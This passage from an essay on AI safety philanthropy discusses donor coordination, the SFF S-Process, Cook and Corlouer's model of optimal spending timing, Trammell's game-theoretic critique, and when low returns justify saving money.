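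Disagreement over funding targets makes coordination harder. One donor privately told GiveWell about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million well, while the donor would have set the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had acted on the donor's plan, it would have recommended that other donors give $1 million less, and SCI would have ended up with about $6.3 million. If the donor had said nothing, SCI would have received about $7.3 million. They agreed on a target of $6.8 million, halfway between those two totals. A funder who took full advantage of such information would get the total it wanted that year, but donors would not share their plans with it the next year.

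GiveWell also decided against frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, since donors would use them to hold back and let others give first. It planned to make an announcement only when a charity was sure to reach its maximum. That compromise seems good for AI scenarios as well, because it would prevent the worst overfunding without letting each donor offset the previous donor's gift.

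Funders could share their estimates of marginal returns before giving any money. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024) describes a system that does this, which helped distribute about $20 million for Jaan Tallinn, one of the larger individual donors to AI safety. Twelve advisers drew a curve for each application showing how much good each additional dollar would do, then revised the curves as they talked. Tallinn set similar curves for how far to defer to each adviser. Software used all the curves to simulate how the money would be divided, so people could notice when an application was attracting too much money before any was paid out.

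The system doesn't require the advisers to agree and tends to favour grants that at least one of them is excited about, so an unusual project can get funded even if its average rating is low. This helps neglected scenarios, but it does little to correct an adviser who is excited about a bad project.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced that it expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including $10 million to $20 million in its main track. From ranges that wide, other donors can learn only roughly how much money is coming, and they can't tell how much will fund work on short-timeline scenarios or on a particular kind of AI. To avoid overshooting when they shift money between scenarios, funders would have to publish their plans for each scenario.

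### Keeping some money for later

A funder who finds low returns everywhere this year can also save her money. The most detailed attempt to work out how fast AI safety funders should spend is *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). It models a single funder who controls all the money the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion, and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

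Each year this funder chooses how much to spend on *research* and how much on *influence* over the way AGI is developed, and invests the rest. Her money initially grows by 20% a year, partly because new donors arrive, but the rate gradually falls to 8.5%. Spending builds up stocks of research and influence, with steeply diminishing returns within each year. Doubling what she spends on one of them in a given year adds only 23% more that year for research and 15% more for influence.

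The stock of research loses about 3% of its value a year as AI systems change. The stock of influence loses half its value in under three years, and influence also becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Together the two stocks determine how prepared the world is, and the model uses an S-shaped curve to convert preparedness into a chance of success if AGI arrived that year. It weights each year's chance by the probability that AGI arrives then, and discounts later success by 2% a year because other catastrophes might happen first. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

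There are about 40 inputs, many of them guesses. The main results, as rough averages for 2022 to 2030, are these shares of capital to spend each year:

| Median forecast for AGI | If safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year and concluded that it should probably spend more. When they treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6% a year, though they tested few combinations.

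Whether harder safety problems favor spending now or saving depends on when AGI arrives. If safety is hard and AGI is near, money saved for later may never be useful. If safety is hard and AGI is far away, the funder can let her investments grow until she can afford to reach the steep part of the S-curve. With a median AGI date of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best schedule scored 39% higher than spending a constant 4% a year, but with a 2050 median and hard safety, it scored less than 2% higher.

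The inputs are now badly out of date. Cook and Corlouer published the model a few weeks before FTX collapsed, and the FTX founder's $17 billion fortune was more than half of their estimate of the community's wealth. A 2030 median was also eight years away then, so the top row now fits someone whose median is about 2034.

More money raises the best spending rate in this model, but that may not mean the donors expected from 2027 should spend very quickly. The model uses the same returns curve every year, so it can't represent a field that needs time to train mentors and grantmakers. Cook and Corlouer list this among its limitations and suggest that returns might be better if funders scaled up slowly.

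*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier model that also treats all donors as one. Its recommended spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with short timelines. The results may differ partly because money left over after AGI arrives has some value in the earlier model and none in the later one. The two models are similar, yet their recommended rates differ by up to a factor of seven, so they are weak support for any particular rate.

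### When nobody controls the whole budget

In a comment on the 2022 model, Trammell said it was broadly on the right track for someone who could allocate the entire AI safety budget. He argued that someone who controls only part of it has to consider what other funders are doing and how they might respond. The problem is then a game, which quickly becomes too hard to solve as details are added. He wasn't sure which of the two approaches was the better guide for AI safety. He also thought the model contained mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending after a warning that AGI was imminent seemed to depend on the units used for money.

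Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after such a warning, so this mistake probably didn't affect them. He hadn't yet gone through the others. He defended the assumption of a single funder as a good enough approximation because people in the field share the goal of avoiding catastrophe. He had built the model for a smaller area with roughly one large funder, and accepted that it fitted AI risk as a whole less well.

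A shared goal isn't enough to justify the approximation, because funders with the same goal can still diverge when they assign different odds, as Ana and Ben do. The approximation will probably get worse if the Anthropic founders and the OpenAI Foundation begin giving large sums based on their own forecasts.

Even if the model's rate is right for the field, a single funder shouldn't simply copy it. If the field should spend 12% this year, everyone else is spending 3%, and she holds a tenth of the money, she would have to spend 93% of hers to bring the average up to 12%. If everyone else is spending 20%, she should save all of it. (Over several years the answer is less extreme, because she also has to consider what others will spend later.)

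Trammell studies a simple version of this game in which two funders with fixed budgets support the same cause and differ only in how much they discount the future. In the outcome he treats as the natural baseline, the impatient funder pays for everything until her money is gone, and the patient funder starts spending only after that. Other outcomes are possible if the funders can make credible promises or threats.

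Funders with different AI timelines behave much like funders with different discount rates, because a 20% chance each year that AI arrives reduces the value of later spending roughly as a 20% discount rate would. Suppose two funders have equal budgets, logarithmic returns, and discount rates of 20% and 5%. If they commit to their plans at the same time, the formulas imply that the impatient funder pays for the first eight years. If she can move first, she spends her whole budget in just over five years, because she knows the patient funder will then have to take over.

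The patient funder would like the impatient funder to spend more slowly but can't do much about it, and spending early himself would only crowd the early years further. Trammell finds that when impatient funders control most of the money, forcing a small patient funder to pay out a minimum share each year is almost as bad for that funder as confiscating the money. This is a good reply to the complaint that donors who hold money back are neglecting their duty, but it assumes there will be a later period when the money is useful.

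### When low returns are a reason to wait

Whether a funder should wait depends on why returns are low. If money has arrived faster than grantmakers can read proposals, returns should recover as the field hires more people. If researchers have already solved the easier problems, returns probably won't recover, and may fall further as the expected backlog of unspent money reaches the field.

She should wait if

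growth of her savings × chance that the money is still in time × (marginal return later ÷ marginal return now) > 1.

With investment growth of 7% a year, the marginal return would have to reach at least this multiple of its present value:

| Chance each year that AI arrives | To justify waiting one year | To justify waiting three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 15% | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| 30% | 1.34 | 2.38 |

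At 3% a year, waiting is worthwhile even if returns fall slightly, but at 30%, returns would have to more than double within three years to justify it. They could plausibly recover that much if a temporary shortage of grantmakers is holding them down, but the funder would need evidence that somebody is hiring and training more. The table also overstates the value of waiting for projects that need several years of sequential steps, because money that arrives before AI does can still be too late for them.

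A funder can save money for one scenario while spending on another. If scenario A is crowded this year because its organisations can't hire fast enough, she can save for A or give to scenario B now. Funding a single good applicant in B may be worth more than a rushed grant in A or another year of interest.

She may also be able to fund work that makes later grants more useful. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argues that the value of work depends heavily on when people do it, and that more effort should go into improving the field's later work. Training mentors and grantmakers is one way to do this. If the training takes two years to produce benefits and AI has a 30% chance of arriving each year, the chance that the benefits come in time is about one in two.
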